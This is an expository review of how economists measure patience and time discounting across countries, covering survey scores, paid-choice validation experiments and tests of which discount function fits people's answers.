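The places where Gallup interviewed people by telephone are mostly the ones that score as patient. Gallup telephoned people in the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, nearly all of Western Europe and part of the Chinese sample. Almost everywhere else, it interviewed people in person. Telephones are common in rich countries, so this overlap would probably have arisen even if the interview method had no effect on people's answers, but the national averages alone cannot rule out some effect. Iran is one of the few poorer countries where Gallup telephoned, but it offers little help in separating the two explanations because the sums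 of money in its survey questions were wrong.

Differences between countries account for 13.5 per cent of the variation in individual patience, the largest such share among the six traits in the survey. The other 86.5 per cent lies within countries, but part of that is noise. Errors caused by tiredness or mishearing an offer add to the differences within a country but largely cancel out in a national average. Falk and colleagues say that answers to such single questions typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6 when the same people answer again later. Correcting for that much noise would raise the between-country share for patience to between 22 and 27 per cent. With a correlation of 0.33, which they call very conservative, it would be about 41 per cent.

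People within a country therefore differ in patience more than countries do. The 61-country survey found the same, but the samples here are much better. Gaps between populations can still be large. Average patience in the United States, Canada and Australia is 0.94 standard deviations higher than in South America. If scores followed a normal curve, a random person from the first group would be more patient than a random South American about three times in four.

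### Age, sex, mathematics and national income

On average, women score slightly lower than men on patience, by 0.056 standard deviations, but the difference varies considerably by country. In Austria women score 0.29 standard deviations lower than men, while in Afghanistan they score 0.27 higher. Women are less patient in 68 per cent of countries, but the difference is significant even at the 10 per cent level in only 32 per cent.

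Falk and colleagues used people's ratings of their own mathematical skill as a proxy for cognitive ability. Each extra point on the 11-point scale is associated with 0.028 standard deviations more patience, so people who rate themselves 10 are on average 0.28 standard deviations more patient than people in the same country who rate themselves 0. The relation is positive and significant in almost every country. But self-ratings reflect confidence as well as ability, and people who are comfortable with numbers may simply find it easier to see that €154 is a good return on €100.

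In the whole sample, the article's coefficients imply that patience peaks at about age 25 and is nearly a quarter of a standard deviation lower at 65. They don't quite fit the article's description of the middle-aged as the most patient. The researchers also found that patience rises and then falls with age only in members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Elsewhere it declines throughout adulthood. A researcher who studied only rich countries could easily mistake their pattern for a general fact about ageing.

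Patient people are also more likely to save. A score one standard deviation higher is associated with a 3.8-percentage-point increase in the chance of having saved in the previous year. Overall, 26.7 per cent of respondents had saved. The association is positive in more than 90 per cent of countries. These results give some reassurance that the score reflects a disposition that matters outside the interview, and not only how people answer questions.

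Patient countries also tend to be richer. National patience accounts for 39 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of GDP per head, and a country that scores 0.1 higher on patience has, on average, about 30 per cent higher GDP per head. Ruggeri and colleagues found a much weaker relation, but they related GDP to individuals' scores, which vary mostly within countries. Neither result shows whether patience makes countries richer or wealth makes people more patient.

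### Why a patience score gives no discount function

The respondent who scored 14 could have an exact indifference point of €163. The same five answers would then fit an exponential discounter with a yearly rate of 63 per cent, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.63 per year, or a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.65 and δ = 0.944 per year. To give up €100 today, the first would want about €1,151 in five years, the second €415 and the third €205. The staircase uses a single delay that always starts today, so it cannot distinguish these people. For the quasi-hyperbolic discounter, it measures only the product of β and δ.

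Adding the self-rating moves the patience score further from a discount rate, because people with different indifference points can get the same score. The person in the earlier example scored 0.30 with an above-average staircase result and a below-average self-rating. Someone with an exactly average staircase result would also score 0.30 if their self-rating were about one standard deviation above average.

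Standardising the scores then removes the absolute level of patience. If every staircase result in the world had been three steps lower, the standardised scores would be the same, even though everyone would be asking for a higher return. Western Europe's score of 0.49 shows that people there are more patient than the world average, but not whether they want a return of 10 or 60 per cent a year. A researcher could calculate a k from each person's staircase answers, such as 0.61 to 0.65 per year for the person who scored 14, but that k would hold only for a delay of 12 months.

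### Whether other instruments rank countries alike

Countries can be ranked by patience without assuming a discount function, but the ranking should stay similar when the questionnaire changes. Falk and colleagues compared their ranking from the Global Preference Survey with two older measures. The World Values Survey asks people which qualities children should learn at home. Across 60 countries, the share who chose thrift had a rank correlation with patience of only 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was 0.44 for psychologist Geert Hofstede's "long-term orientation" score, which came mainly from IBM employees. This score ranks Eastern European and Asian countries as considerably more patient than the Global Preference Survey does, and Western Europe as considerably less patient. One of its four questions asks how proud people are of their country, so even this much agreement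 is surprising.

*Universal time preference* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2021) made a broader comparison, using ten measures from six international studies. Three measures came from a survey of university students in 53 countries. Others came from GLOBE, a study of national cultures that asked how far people in a society plan for the future and how far they ought to. Another source was the psychologist Robert Levine's study of the pace of life, which measured walking speed, the accuracy of public clocks and the speed of postal service.

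The table gives the correlations of seven of these measures with patience in the Global Preference Survey. The last column converts each correlation into an estimate of how often the measure and the survey would rank two randomly chosen countries in the same order, assuming country averages are roughly normally distributed. Unrelated measures would agree half the time.

| Measure | Correlation | Countries | Pairs in the same order |
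|---|---|---|---|
| How far people do plan ahead (GLOBE) | 0.68 | 43 | 74% |
| Share of students who wait a month for more money | 0.63 | 40 | 72% |
| Pace of life | 0.60 | 23 | 70% |
| Students' β | 0.54 | 40 | 68% |
| Students' δ | 0.38 | 40 | 62% |
| Long-term orientation (World Values Survey) | 0.36 | 61 | 62% |
| How far people ought to plan ahead (GLOBE) | −0.54 | 43 | 32% |

Choices about money agree fairly well with reports of how people in a country behave. One measure is about euros and the other is about planning, so the agreement is hard to explain as an accident of wording. But even two questionnaires with the same kind of choice, between money now and more money later, have a correlation of 0.63, which means they rank more than a quarter of country pairs in opposite order.

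Questions about values are a worse guide to a country's patience. Countries where people think society ought to plan more tend to be less patient, perhaps because people ask for more planning where they see too little of it. The World Values Survey figure also depends on how researchers combine the answers. Rieger and colleagues obtained 0.36 using several questions, about tradition as well as thrift, while Falk and colleagues had obtained 0.09 using thrift alone.

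### One factor from ten measures

Rieger and colleagues put the ten measures on the same scale and looked for what they have in common using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation as possible. The resulting factor accounts for 30.9 per cent of the variation, whereas ten unrelated measures would give a figure not much more than 10 per cent. More than two-thirds of the variation remains outside the factor. When they kept only one measure from each study, the factor's share was 37.7 per cent.

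These figures are difficult to judge because some data are missing. Two of the ten measures cover only nine countries, and Rieger and colleagues filled the gaps with averages, which tends to weaken correlations and so understate the common factor. They also report a reliability coefficient of 0.893, close to the maximum of 1. But at most five countries have figures on all ten measures, and such calculations usually use only complete cases. If this one did, the coefficient provides very little information about the other countries.

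All ten measures load positively on the factor, so the researchers must have reversed the GLOBE question about how far people ought to plan. A country therefore scores as less patient if its people say that society should give more thought to the future. The data support the reversal, since the original measure correlates negatively with nearly all the others, but it makes "universal time preference" a less obvious name for the factor.

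The factor gives scores for 117 countries and regions, each an average of the measures available there. Countries with little data tend to get extreme scores because fewer measures are averaged. For example, a country one standard deviation above average in the Global Preference Survey scores 1 if that is its only measure, but 0.69 if it also has an average result in the World Values Survey. Rieger and colleagues therefore warn against using the scores to rank countries, and recommend giving well-covered countries more weight in any statistical analysis.

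They then tested whether the factor was associated with national outcomes. Patient countries had better credit ratings, more years of schooling, higher scores on the Human Development Index and on an index of resilience to economic disruption, and higher petrol prices, which the researchers used as a sign of environmental policy. Investors in patient countries also required less extra return to hold shares rather than bonds.

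Most of these associations overlap with national wealth. In models that also included the volatility of economic growth, the factor explained an additional 18 to 45 percentage points of the variation. In models that included GDP per head instead, it added only 1 to 5 points, and its relation with petrol prices was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. The remaining relations show that the factor captures more than GDP, but a country's wealth would predict its credit rating nearly as well.

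### A combined data set for 116 countries

*The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer data set, the Synthetic World Aggregate Preferences data. It combines the Global Preference Survey, the World Values Survey and other sources to cover 116 countries, 40 more than the Global Preference Survey. *The Cultural Geography of Choice* (190researchblog), a summary published by an economics research network, reports that country rankings are remarkably stable across representative samples. The summary treats this as evidence of real differences in disposition, rather than effects of survey design or of how people in different cultures understand a question.

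Stable rankings count against the possibility that one badly translated question produced the pattern. They are weaker evidence about disposition, because a circumstance that affects people's answers to every questionnaire, such as high inflation, would also produce stable rankings. The combined data set is not an independent check on the Global Preference Survey, because it includes that survey's data and five of the six researchers who compiled it also created the survey.

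Several of the earlier relations also appear in the combined work. Women are less patient than men in most countries, people with higher incomes are more patient, and patient countries have higher GDP per head, better educational results and stronger democratic institutions. But Becker and colleagues also find "some systematic divergences by measurement approach". These divergences qualify the claim of stability, which the blog limits to representative samples. Many other international data sets come from students, employees of one company or people who responded to a survey link.

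The measures agree most about which regions are the most and least patient. Both the Global Preference Survey and the common factor of Rieger and colleagues rank Northern Europe and the English-speaking countries as patient and South America as impatient. The 61-country survey broadly fits this pattern, with Denmark, Switzerland and Japan among its most patient countries and Argentina as its least patient. The positions of other regions vary more. South and East Asia is exactly average in the Global Preference Survey but medium to high on the common factor. Eastern Europe is below average in the Global Preference Survey, mixed on the common factor and considerably more patient on Hofstede's measure. A comparison between Sweden and Argentina would probably give the same result with any of the better measures, but one between Poland and Thailand could depend on the questionnaire.

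## Paid experiments and how well survey answers match them

Nobody in the 61-country survey or the Global Preference Survey received the money they chose. Falk and colleagues had checked the Global Preference Survey's two patience questions against paid choices, but only among German students. People elsewhere may answer a survey one way and choose another when money is at stake. Even if a survey correctly identifies the more patient people, everyone might want a higher or lower return for waiting once the payment is real.

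### Paid choices at universities in five countries

Kosfeld and colleagues repeated the German comparison with 1,932 students: 395 in Xiamen in China, 397 in Bogotá, 389 in Tehran, 383 in Nairobi and 368 in Santa Barbara, California. Each student came to a laboratory twice, a week apart. They made paid choices between earlier and later amounts of money in one session and answered the survey questions about patience in the other. The week's gap made it harder to copy an earlier answer.

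The paid part had two price lists of 25 choices each. Each choice was between 1,600 points today and a larger number in 12 months, and the researchers paid out one randomly selected choice from each list. They set the value of a point in each country using the price of a comparable food item, similar to the Big Mac Index, so that a point would buy about the same amount everywhere. The 1,600 points were worth $16 in the United States, 64 yuan in China and 480 shillings in Kenya. *Measuring Economic Preferences with Surveys and Behavioral Experiments* (Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on three of the countries, puts average earnings from both sessions at €52 in China, €39 in Iran and €20 in Kenya.

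The local laboratory guaranteed the delayed payments, sent them through a digital service that students already knew, and promised to increase them in line with inflation. That promise improves on the Global Preference Survey, which only asked people to imagine stable prices. For students who believed it, expected inflation was no reason to take the money early.

### How well the survey predicted paid choices

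The first two columns of figures show how strongly each survey question predicted paid patience with the other held constant. A coefficient of 0.41 means a student one standard deviation more patient on the hypothetical choices was 0.41 standard deviations more patient on the paid lists. The last column gives the correlation between paid choices and the patience score that combines both questions. The German figures come from the original study.

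| Country | Hypothetical choices | Self-rating | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| China | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| United States | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Colombia | 0.30 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Iran | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Kenya | 0.19 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.21 |

In Germany, China and the United States, the survey score correlates with paid choices at about 0.5. That is about as high as one could expect, because when people answer a question like this twice, their two answers typically correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6. In Kenya, the survey score accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in paid choices.

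The use of a short, five-question staircase does not explain the Kenyan result. Students also completed a hypothetical list that closely resembled the paid ones, with 25 choices between €100 today and up to €185 in 12 months. The coefficient for this list was 0.47 in both China and the United States, but below 0.2 in Kenya and Iran. Few Kenyan students misunderstood the task, since 360 of the 383 correctly answered the practice questions about the paid lists.

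Kenyan and Iranian students may have answered less consistently from week to week, whether or not the money was real. Or real payments may have raised concerns that imaginary ones did not, such as whether the laboratory would pay. Asking students to repeat the paid lists a week later would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Low-income residents of Nairobi

Bauer, Chytilová and Miguel (2020), in *Using survey questions to measure preferences*, ran a similar test with 123 residents of Kibera, a poor neighbourhood of Nairobi. Participants had an average income of about $3 a day, more than half were unemployed, and about 30 per cent had never attended secondary school. They too came twice, a week apart, and made 25 paid choices between money now and a larger sum later. They earned an average of 820 shillings from the experiments, about two and a half days' typical earnings.

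The later payment came after three months instead of a year. In a small pilot with the one-year delay, nearly everyone had chosen the most impatient option, which would have made it impossible to tell participants apart. The shorter delay solved that problem, but the results therefore do not show how well a survey predicts paid choices over 12 months in Kibera. If many of the Nairobi students also took the money today in most rows of their 12-month lists, that could partly explain their weak correlations.

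The correlation between hypothetical and paid choices was 0.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.54), compared with 0.55 in Germany. The correlation between self-ratings and paid choices was 0.06, and its interval of −0.12 to 0.23 excludes the German figure of 0.41. This correlation was no stronger among participants with above-average schooling, and the result for university students in the same city was also weak. Both findings are evidence against lack of education as the main explanation.

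The 0.40 may partly reflect participants remembering their earlier answers and trying to be consistent. Bauer and colleagues tested memory by giving participants ten letters to memorise in the first week and asking for them again in the second. People with good memories drove the match between hypothetical and paid choices for time preference, but not for most other preferences.

### Why a self-rating cannot stand in for a choice

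Kosfeld and colleagues also used principal component analysis to see which patience questions drew related answers. The paid lists, the hypothetical list and the staircase all fell on one component. Self-ratings of willingness to wait fell on two others, one mostly about finances and one more general. They concluded that choices and self-ratings measure different aspects of patience, and that neither can easily replace the other.

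The separate components are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. The method always produces uncorrelated components, and questions can end up in the same component just because they look alike. All the choice questions here offer money today or more money in 12 months. When all six preferences were analyzed together, these questions also grouped with choices between lotteries and safe payments. This may be because people who dislike risk are also wary of later payments, or because some people are more comfortable with price lists.

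The correlation between self-rated patience and paid choices is more informative. It was 0.28 across all the countries, so paid choices do not explain most of the variation in self-ratings.

In *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025) show why even a much higher correlation would not make two measures interchangeable. If self-rated patience had a correlation of 0.9 with patience measured through paid choices, the paid measure could still have a correlation of 0.22 with income while the self-ratings had one of −0.22. This could happen if the part of the self-ratings unrelated to paid choices reflected something else related to income, such as modesty.

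If two measures have a correlation of r, their correlations with a third variable can have opposite signs and each be as large as the square root of (1 − r)/2. For the correlation of 0.28 in Kosfeld and colleagues, that limit is 0.6. A researcher could therefore find that richer people rate themselves as much less patient, even if they are much more patient in paid choices. The actual error may be smaller, but a correlation of 0.28 does not rule out one this large.

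The data suggest that self-ratings match paid choices less closely than the original German study found. Chapman and colleagues combined eight data sets with about 13,000 participants. The data came mostly from the United States, including two representative samples, but also included a large sample of people with little education in the United Kingdom. They compared self-ratings with paid choices for six preferences, and measured impatience twice to correct for random errors. Even after such corrections, the correlations averaged only about two-thirds of those in the German study. When they ranked US states on each preference, the ranking from self-ratings was largely unrelated to the one from paid choices.

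Self-ratings also suggested that people with higher cognitive ability were more impatient, contrary to most earlier research. This may be partly because participants with lower cognitive ability were much more likely to choose 0, 5 or 10 on the scale, which can create a correlation with ability that has nothing to do with patience. However, the study's impatience question does not appear to be the self-rating used in the Global Preference Survey's patience score, so the results are better evidence about self-ratings in general than about that item.

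Paid choices may not be the better measure for every purpose. In Kosfeld and colleagues' study, self-ratings were at least as good as paid choices at predicting whether students saved money. But saving was also self-reported, and students who like to think of themselves as prudent might exaggerate both their patience and their saving. Students made more patient paid choices in countries with a higher Human Development Index, while their self-ratings showed no such pattern. The study covered only six countries, too few to put much weight on this result.

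For studying how people choose between sums of money, the hypothetical choices are better used on their own than as part of the combined patience score. That score gives the self-rating the same weight in every country, including Kenya, where the self-rating barely predicted paid choices.

### A paid survey in eight European countries

Samples of students or residents of one neighbourhood cannot show how a whole population chooses. In *Individual characteristics associated with risk and time preferences*, Meissner, Gassmann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 15,055 adults online in the summer of 2016, with quotas for sex, age and region, in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The analysis covers the 12,612 who gave their income and education.

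Each person made 35 choices between earlier and later payments or between lotteries. Just over half had a 1 per cent chance of being paid for one of those choices, so each of their answers had about a 1 in 3,500 chance of counting. The others knew that their choices were hypothetical. In total, 75 people received money, an average of about €54 each.

Meissner and colleagues estimated an average discount rate of 28 per cent per year. This is lower than the return people wanted on their money, because the model also allows for the possibility that each extra euro matters less than the one before. It treats the value of a sum as proportional to the sum raised to the power 0.54. A payment in a year must therefore be large enough for its value, and not its amount, to be 28 per cent higher:

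100 × 1.28^(1/0.54) ≈ 158

Leaving aside present bias, the average respondent would want about €158 in a year to give up €100 now. That is a return of 58 per cent, about twice what the discount rate suggests.

The size of this gap varies between countries. In Sweden, the estimated power was 0.66, so a discount rate of 28 per cent would mean wanting about €145 in a year instead of €100 now. In Poland it was 0.32, and the same rate would mean wanting about €216. People in two countries can therefore have the same discount rate in this model and still make very different choices about money. To compare these rates with those from other surveys, a researcher first has to convert them back into sums of money.

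Romania had the highest estimated discount rate, at 51 per cent, and France the lowest, at 22 per cent. People in Italy, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom discounted more than people in Germany, with income, education and other characteristics held constant. Men discounted more than women, whereas Falk and colleagues found a small average difference in the opposite direction. The results may differ as much because the studies covered different countries as because they used different methods.

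The survey estimated present bias at only 0.01, equivalent to a β of about 0.99, and Romanians were on average slightly biased in the other direction. But the earliest payment came after a week, because the researchers had to post a prepaid card. If a week's delay is enough to make a payment no longer immediate, β applies equally to both options and has no effect on the choice, so even a strongly present-biased person would look consistent. Meissner and colleagues warn that their estimate is probably too low.

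### Whether people choose differently when the money is real

A correlation between paid and hypothetical choices cannot show whether people are equally patient in both. If everyone wanted an extra 20 percentage points of interest to wait when the money was real, the correlation would stay the same. To find such a difference, researchers need to compare average patience in real and hypothetical choices, made either by the same people or by separate groups.

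*Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier comparisons of real and hypothetical choices. Most found no significant difference, but they usually involved students in a laboratory or had only 6 to 60 participants. One study of rural households in Uganda found no significant difference across six kinds of goods, though everyone answered the real and hypothetical questions in the same order.

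Brañas-Garza and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 120 students in Seville and 721 people in seven villages in Kano province, northern Nigeria. They randomly assigned each person to real payment, hypothetical payment or a one-in-ten chance of payment. Participants made ten choices between money today and money in one month, then ten between money in one month and money in seven months. In Nigeria, the earlier payment was always 400 naira, and the later one rose from 400 to 640. A person paid for every task in the experiment could expect to earn about a day's wage.

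Nigerian participants offered hypothetical payments chose to wait, on average, 0.06 more times in the first ten choices than those offered real payments, and 0.37 more times in the second ten. Neither difference was significant. In Spain, the differences were 0.00 and 0.10. The researchers concluded that hypothetical questions are a good alternative to paid ones.

This seems right as a rough guide, but the data don't rule out moderate differences. Each Spanish group had only about 40 students, so a true difference of one choice in ten could easily have gone unnoticed. The Nigerian sample was much larger, but 65 per cent took the earlier payment in all of the first ten choices, and 80 per cent in all of the second ten. If someone already refuses every later payment when the money is hypothetical, the list cannot measure whether real money would make them even less patient.

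Meissner and colleagues did find that people with a chance of being paid discounted the future more than those making hypothetical choices, but were less present-biased. This comparison had far more participants, but a 1 per cent chance of payment is very different from certain payment. In Nigeria, people with a one-in-ten chance of payment chose to wait slightly more often over the longer delay than people who were certain to be paid. In Spain, they chose to wait slightly less often over the shorter delay, although that result was only marginally significant. Brañas-Garza and colleagues conclude that paying a random few is a poor substitute for paying everyone. Because the differences in Nigeria and Spain run in opposite directions, it is hard to know which way to correct for paying only some participants.

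### Whether people trust the later payment

A person who takes 400 naira today over 640 naira in a month may require a return of more than 60 per cent for one month, or may doubt that the 640 naira will arrive. Suppose someone does not discount at all but thinks the later payment has only a 60 per cent chance of arriving. The promise of 640 naira is then worth 384 on average, so the person takes the 400 in every row and looks as impatient as the list allows.

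This is a serious concern where people have little experience of researchers keeping such promises. Many people in poor communities have no bank account, and they often change the phone numbers that researchers may need to reach them months later. The Nigerian payments came as phone credit. A villager whose interviewer has left would also find it much harder to complain about a missing payment than a university student who can return to the laboratory.

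Doubt can also look like a particular form of discounting. If a person thinks every delayed payment has the same 60 per cent chance of arriving, the doubt has the same effect as a β of 0.6. It makes the person favour money today over money in a month, but doesn't affect a choice between one month and seven, because both payments are equally doubtful. If the doubt instead grows by a constant proportion each month, it looks like exponential discounting. A monthly risk of about 7.5 per cent that the payment falls through would make an otherwise patient person choose 400 naira in one month over 640 in seven.

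General distrust of delayed payments therefore cannot fully explain the Nigerians' impatience over the longer delay. Their impatience could also come from doubt about payment that grows with the delay, from discounting or from an urgent need for money. Impatience this strong also occurs outside poor countries. Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite a study of Spanish Gitanos, a Roma minority, in which 48 per cent took the earlier payment in all 20 choices over the same longer delay.

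Nigerian participants making hypothetical choices were not noticeably more willing to wait than those choosing between real payments. This suggests that distrust did not explain much of their impatience, since a researcher can stipulate that hypothetical money will arrive. But people may judge an imaginary offer by how such offers usually turn out, so someone used to broken promises could be just as wary of hypothetical money. Comparing real and hypothetical choices would not detect this distrust.

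Researchers can make the two payments equally trustworthy by delaying both and sending them the same way, as Meissner and colleagues did with their prepaid cards. But measuring present bias requires offering money today, and then participants can be sure of only the earlier payment.

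## Whether one discount function fits every population

Measuring the shape of a discount curve requires asking the same people about several delays. In the widest such study, *How time preferences differ*, Wang, Rieger and Hens (2016) surveyed university students in 53 countries and reported hyperbolic discounting in every one. They meant that people discount the near future more than the far future, which is a weaker claim than that the formula V = A/(1 + kD) fits their answers.

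### Two matching questions in 53 countries

The students answered three questions about delayed money. In one, they chose between a payment this month and a larger one next month ($3,400 or $3,800 in the American version). In the other two, which were matching questions, they wrote down how much money in one year, and then in ten years, would be as attractive as $100 now. Rieger and colleagues note that all the questions were hypothetical.

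The two matching sums are enough to calculate β and δ, the two parameters of quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Call the sums X₁ and X₁₀. Each must be worth $100 now:

β × δ × X₁ = 100 and β × δ¹⁰ × X₁₀ = 100

Dividing one equation by the other removes β and leaves δ⁹ = X₁/X₁₀. If the typical student in some country wants $150 in a year and $400 in ten years, δ is the ninth root of 150/400, or about 0.897, and β is 100/(0.897 × 150), or about 0.743. On this reading, the student discounts any delayed payment by about a quarter, and by about a further 10 per cent for each year of waiting.

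Wang and colleagues compared the results with Geert Hofstede's cultural scores, holding GDP, growth and inflation constant. Students were more willing to wait in countries that scored high on individualism and long-term orientation. Hyperbolic discounting was stronger in countries that scored high on uncertainty avoidance, which measures how uncomfortable a society is with ambiguity. That last relation might have little to do with time, because wariness of uncertain later payments also lowers the estimated β.

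Countries also differed more in their discounting over one year than over ten, partly because the same proportional change in an answer changes the yearly rate more over one year. If a student's one-year answer rises by an eighth, from $150 to about $169, the yearly rate rises from 50 to 69 per cent. The same proportional rise in the ten-year answer, from $400 to $450, raises it only from 14.9 to 16.2 per cent.

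### How little two delays reveal

Answers at two delays are enough to count against exponential discounting. Someone who wanted 50 per cent more for every year of waiting would ask for $5,767 after ten years, but the student in the example asks for $400.

They are not enough to choose a replacement. The quasi-hyperbolic formula has two unknowns and the survey supplied two answers, so it fits each country perfectly whatever the answers are. So can other curves with two parameters, including a version of the hyperbola that many psychologists use:

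V = A / (1 + kD)^s

When the power s is 1, this is the ordinary hyperbolic curve. When s is below 1, the curve flattens out more at long delays. With k = 1.035 per year and s = 0.571, it also produces $150 after one year and $400 after ten. At other delays it gives very different answers from the quasi-hyperbolic curve:

| Delay | Sum wanted instead of $100 now, quasi-hyperbolic | Sum wanted, hyperbola with power s |
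|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $136 | $105 |
| 1 year | $150 | $150 |
| 5 years | $232 | $283 |
| 10 years | $400 | $400 |
| 30 years | $3,537 | $723 |

The one-month row matters most for interpreting β as a measure of present bias. The quasi-hyperbolic curve applies the full β penalty to any delay, however short, but the survey's matching questions covered no delay shorter than a year. A student who adds $50 for each year of waiting would answer $150 and $600, which fits an ordinary hyperbola with k = 0.5 per year. The same calculation would give that student β = 0.78 and δ = 0.86, although the student's rule attaches no special value to money today.

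The ordinary hyperbolic discount function can fail to fit people's answers at just three delays. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) recounts an early experiment in which the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. A hyperbolic discounter should have the same k at every delay, but these answers imply a k of 4 per year at one month, 2.33 at one year and 0.57 at ten years. A person with k = 2.33 would have asked for $365 after ten years.

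Frederick and colleagues also plotted the discount rates from many experiments against the length of the delays. Rates were lower in studies with longer delays, but only when the plot included studies with delays of less than a year. Without those studies, the correlation was almost exactly zero, whereas an ordinary hyperbola predicts that the rate keeps falling. The comparison is rough, since the studies used different people and questions, but it suggests that the steep part of the curve is near the start.

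### Seven delays for American, Chinese and Japanese students

Researchers need to test more delays to see more of the discount curve. Du, Green and Myerson (2002), in *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Discounting Delayed and Probabilistic Rewards*, used seven delays, from one month to 20 years, with 28 American, 28 Chinese and 23 Japanese graduate students.

The computer started with a choice such as $100 now or $200 in three months, then adjusted the immediate sum after each choice. Six choices narrowed the present value of the $200 to within about $3. The students also did this for $10,000, with the two amounts in random order. All the money was hypothetical.

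Du and colleagues fitted the hyperbola with the power s to each group's median values. They used the same s for both sums and a separate k for each, because people discount large sums less steeply. The curve accounted for more than 97 per cent of the variation in all three groups. When they fitted it to each student separately, it typically accounted for 94 per cent of the variation for Americans and 96 per cent for Chinese and Japanese students.

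These fits are good, but any smooth curve that falls from near the full value to a low one will fit fairly well. For example, if the hyperbola in the table above is used to produce seven exact values at the delays Du and colleagues used, a quasi-hyperbolic curve with β = 0.86 and δ = 0.86 still accounts for 91 per cent of the variation, even though it has the wrong shape. The article shows that one family of curves can describe all three groups, but it doesn't report how well any rival curve fitted the students' answers, so another family might describe them better.

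The students were also a narrow sample of their countries. They all attended universities in St Louis, Missouri, and the Chinese and Japanese students had chosen to move abroad, on average about a year earlier. Du and colleagues recommend repeating the test in people's own countries.

### Comparing functions person by person

A discount curve that fits a population's average may not fit any individual in it. Suppose half of a population discounts exponentially at 5 per cent a year and the other half at 100 per cent. On average, they value $100 in a year at about $73, which implies a yearly rate of 38 per cent. They value $100 in ten years at about $31, which implies a yearly rate of only 12.5 per cent. The implied rate falls, making the average look hyperbolic, because the impatient half adds almost nothing to the average by the tenth year.

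If people all discount exponentially but at different rates, the mean of their curves is not exponential, but the median is, because the same person is in the middle at every delay. Du and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used medians, so a mixture of exponential discounters cannot explain their results. But a median can still hide differences in the shapes of individual curves.

Cavagnaro, Aranovich and colleagues (2016) looked for such people in *On the functional form of temporal discounting*. They compared six popular functions, including the exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic ones. A computer used each person's earlier answers to choose the next question that would best distinguish the functions. This solves a problem with fixed questionnaires, where the functions may predict the same answer to most questions.

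None of the six functions described everyone. Some people became less impatient as both payments moved further away, as a hyperbolic discounter would, while others became more impatient. Someone in the second group might want 5 per cent interest to wait from today until next year, and 15 per cent to wait from next year until the year after. The hyperbola used by Du and colleagues cannot produce that pattern, because its discount rate falls with delay for every positive k and s. A quasi-hyperbolic curve with β below 1 cannot produce it either.

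If different discount functions fit different people in a single sample, it is odd to ask which function fits a whole country. Two countries could have the same median curve but quite different mixes of individual curves.

### Why preference reversals are a weak test of the hyperbola

Researchers without time for a long series of questions often look for preference reversals instead, which hyperbolic discounting allows and exponential discounting does not. They might offer a choice between $500 now and $550 in a year, then delay both payments by a year.

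Yet very few hyperbolic discounters would reverse. A person takes the $500 now only if it is worth more than the delayed $550:

500 > 550/(1 + k), which means k > 0.100 per year

Once both payments are a year further away, the person waits only if the later one is worth more:

550/(1 + 2k) > 500/(1 + k), which means k < 0.111 per year

Only people whose k lies between 0.100 and 0.111 reverse their preferences. If k were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 in a population of perfect hyperbolic discounters, only 2.2 per cent would reverse, and the rest would look exactly like exponential discounters.

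With these two sums, a shift of n years (for n less than ten) produces a reversal if k is between 0.1 and 1/(10 − n), so a longer shift widens the range.

| Both payments move back by | People reverse if k per year is |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.100 to 0.111 |
| 2 years | 0.100 to 0.125 |
| 5 years | 0.100 to 0.200 |
| 8 years | 0.100 to 0.500 |

Larger premiums also help. With $500 and $750, a shift of one year catches everyone with a k between 0.5 and 1.0.

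Apparent reversals caused by careless answers can easily outnumber the few real ones. Someone with k = 0.3 prefers the $500 in both questions. If that person picks the wrong option one time in ten, they will seem to reverse 9 per cent of the time, taking the earlier money in the first question and waiting in the second. This is four times the rate of real reversals in the population above.

The test works better for quasi-hyperbolic discounting. With β = 0.8, a person reverses at any δ between 0.91 and 1, which includes everyone whose yearly discount rate, excluding the one-off penalty, is below 10 per cent. Common true reversals after a short shift would therefore favour the quasi-hyperbolic curve, but rare ones would not be evidence against the exponential or the hyperbola.

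### Other reasons for a falling discount rate

In both cross-cultural studies, every delay started today. A ten-year delay therefore reached further into the future than a one-year delay and also covered a longer interval. Either difference could explain a lower yearly discount rate over ten years than over one, but only an effect of the first would be hyperbolic discounting.

In 2001, Read ran experiments that separated hyperbolic discounting from subadditivity. In the key comparison, as Frederick and colleagues describe it, he measured discounting over 24 months and over each of the three eight-month intervals within them, starting now, after eight months and after 16 months. A hyperbolic discounter should be most impatient over the first interval. Read found about the same rate in all three, but together those rates implied more discounting than people showed over the undivided 24 months.

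Suppose a person wants 20 per cent more for an eight-month wait, whenever it starts, but only 50 per cent more for a 24-month wait. The first answer implies a yearly discount rate of 31 per cent and the second a rate of 22 per cent. If all the questions start today, the rate seems to fall over time, though the person is no more patient about the distant future than about the near one. This person would therefore look hyperbolic in the 53-country survey.

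In *Discounting by Intervals* (2006), Scholten and Read found that for very short intervals the discount rate rose as the interval grew, the opposite of the pattern in Read's earlier account. They proposed that the rate depends both on how far away the payments are and on how far apart they are. That allows for some true decline in impatience, but researchers would have to vary the two distances separately to measure it.

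People may instead compare the two sums with each other and the two dates with each other, without working out present values. In *Money Earlier or Later?*, Ericson, White and colleagues (2015) tested a model of this kind. In the model, people weigh up four comparisons: the difference between the sums in dollars and as a percentage, and the difference between the dates in absolute and percentage terms.

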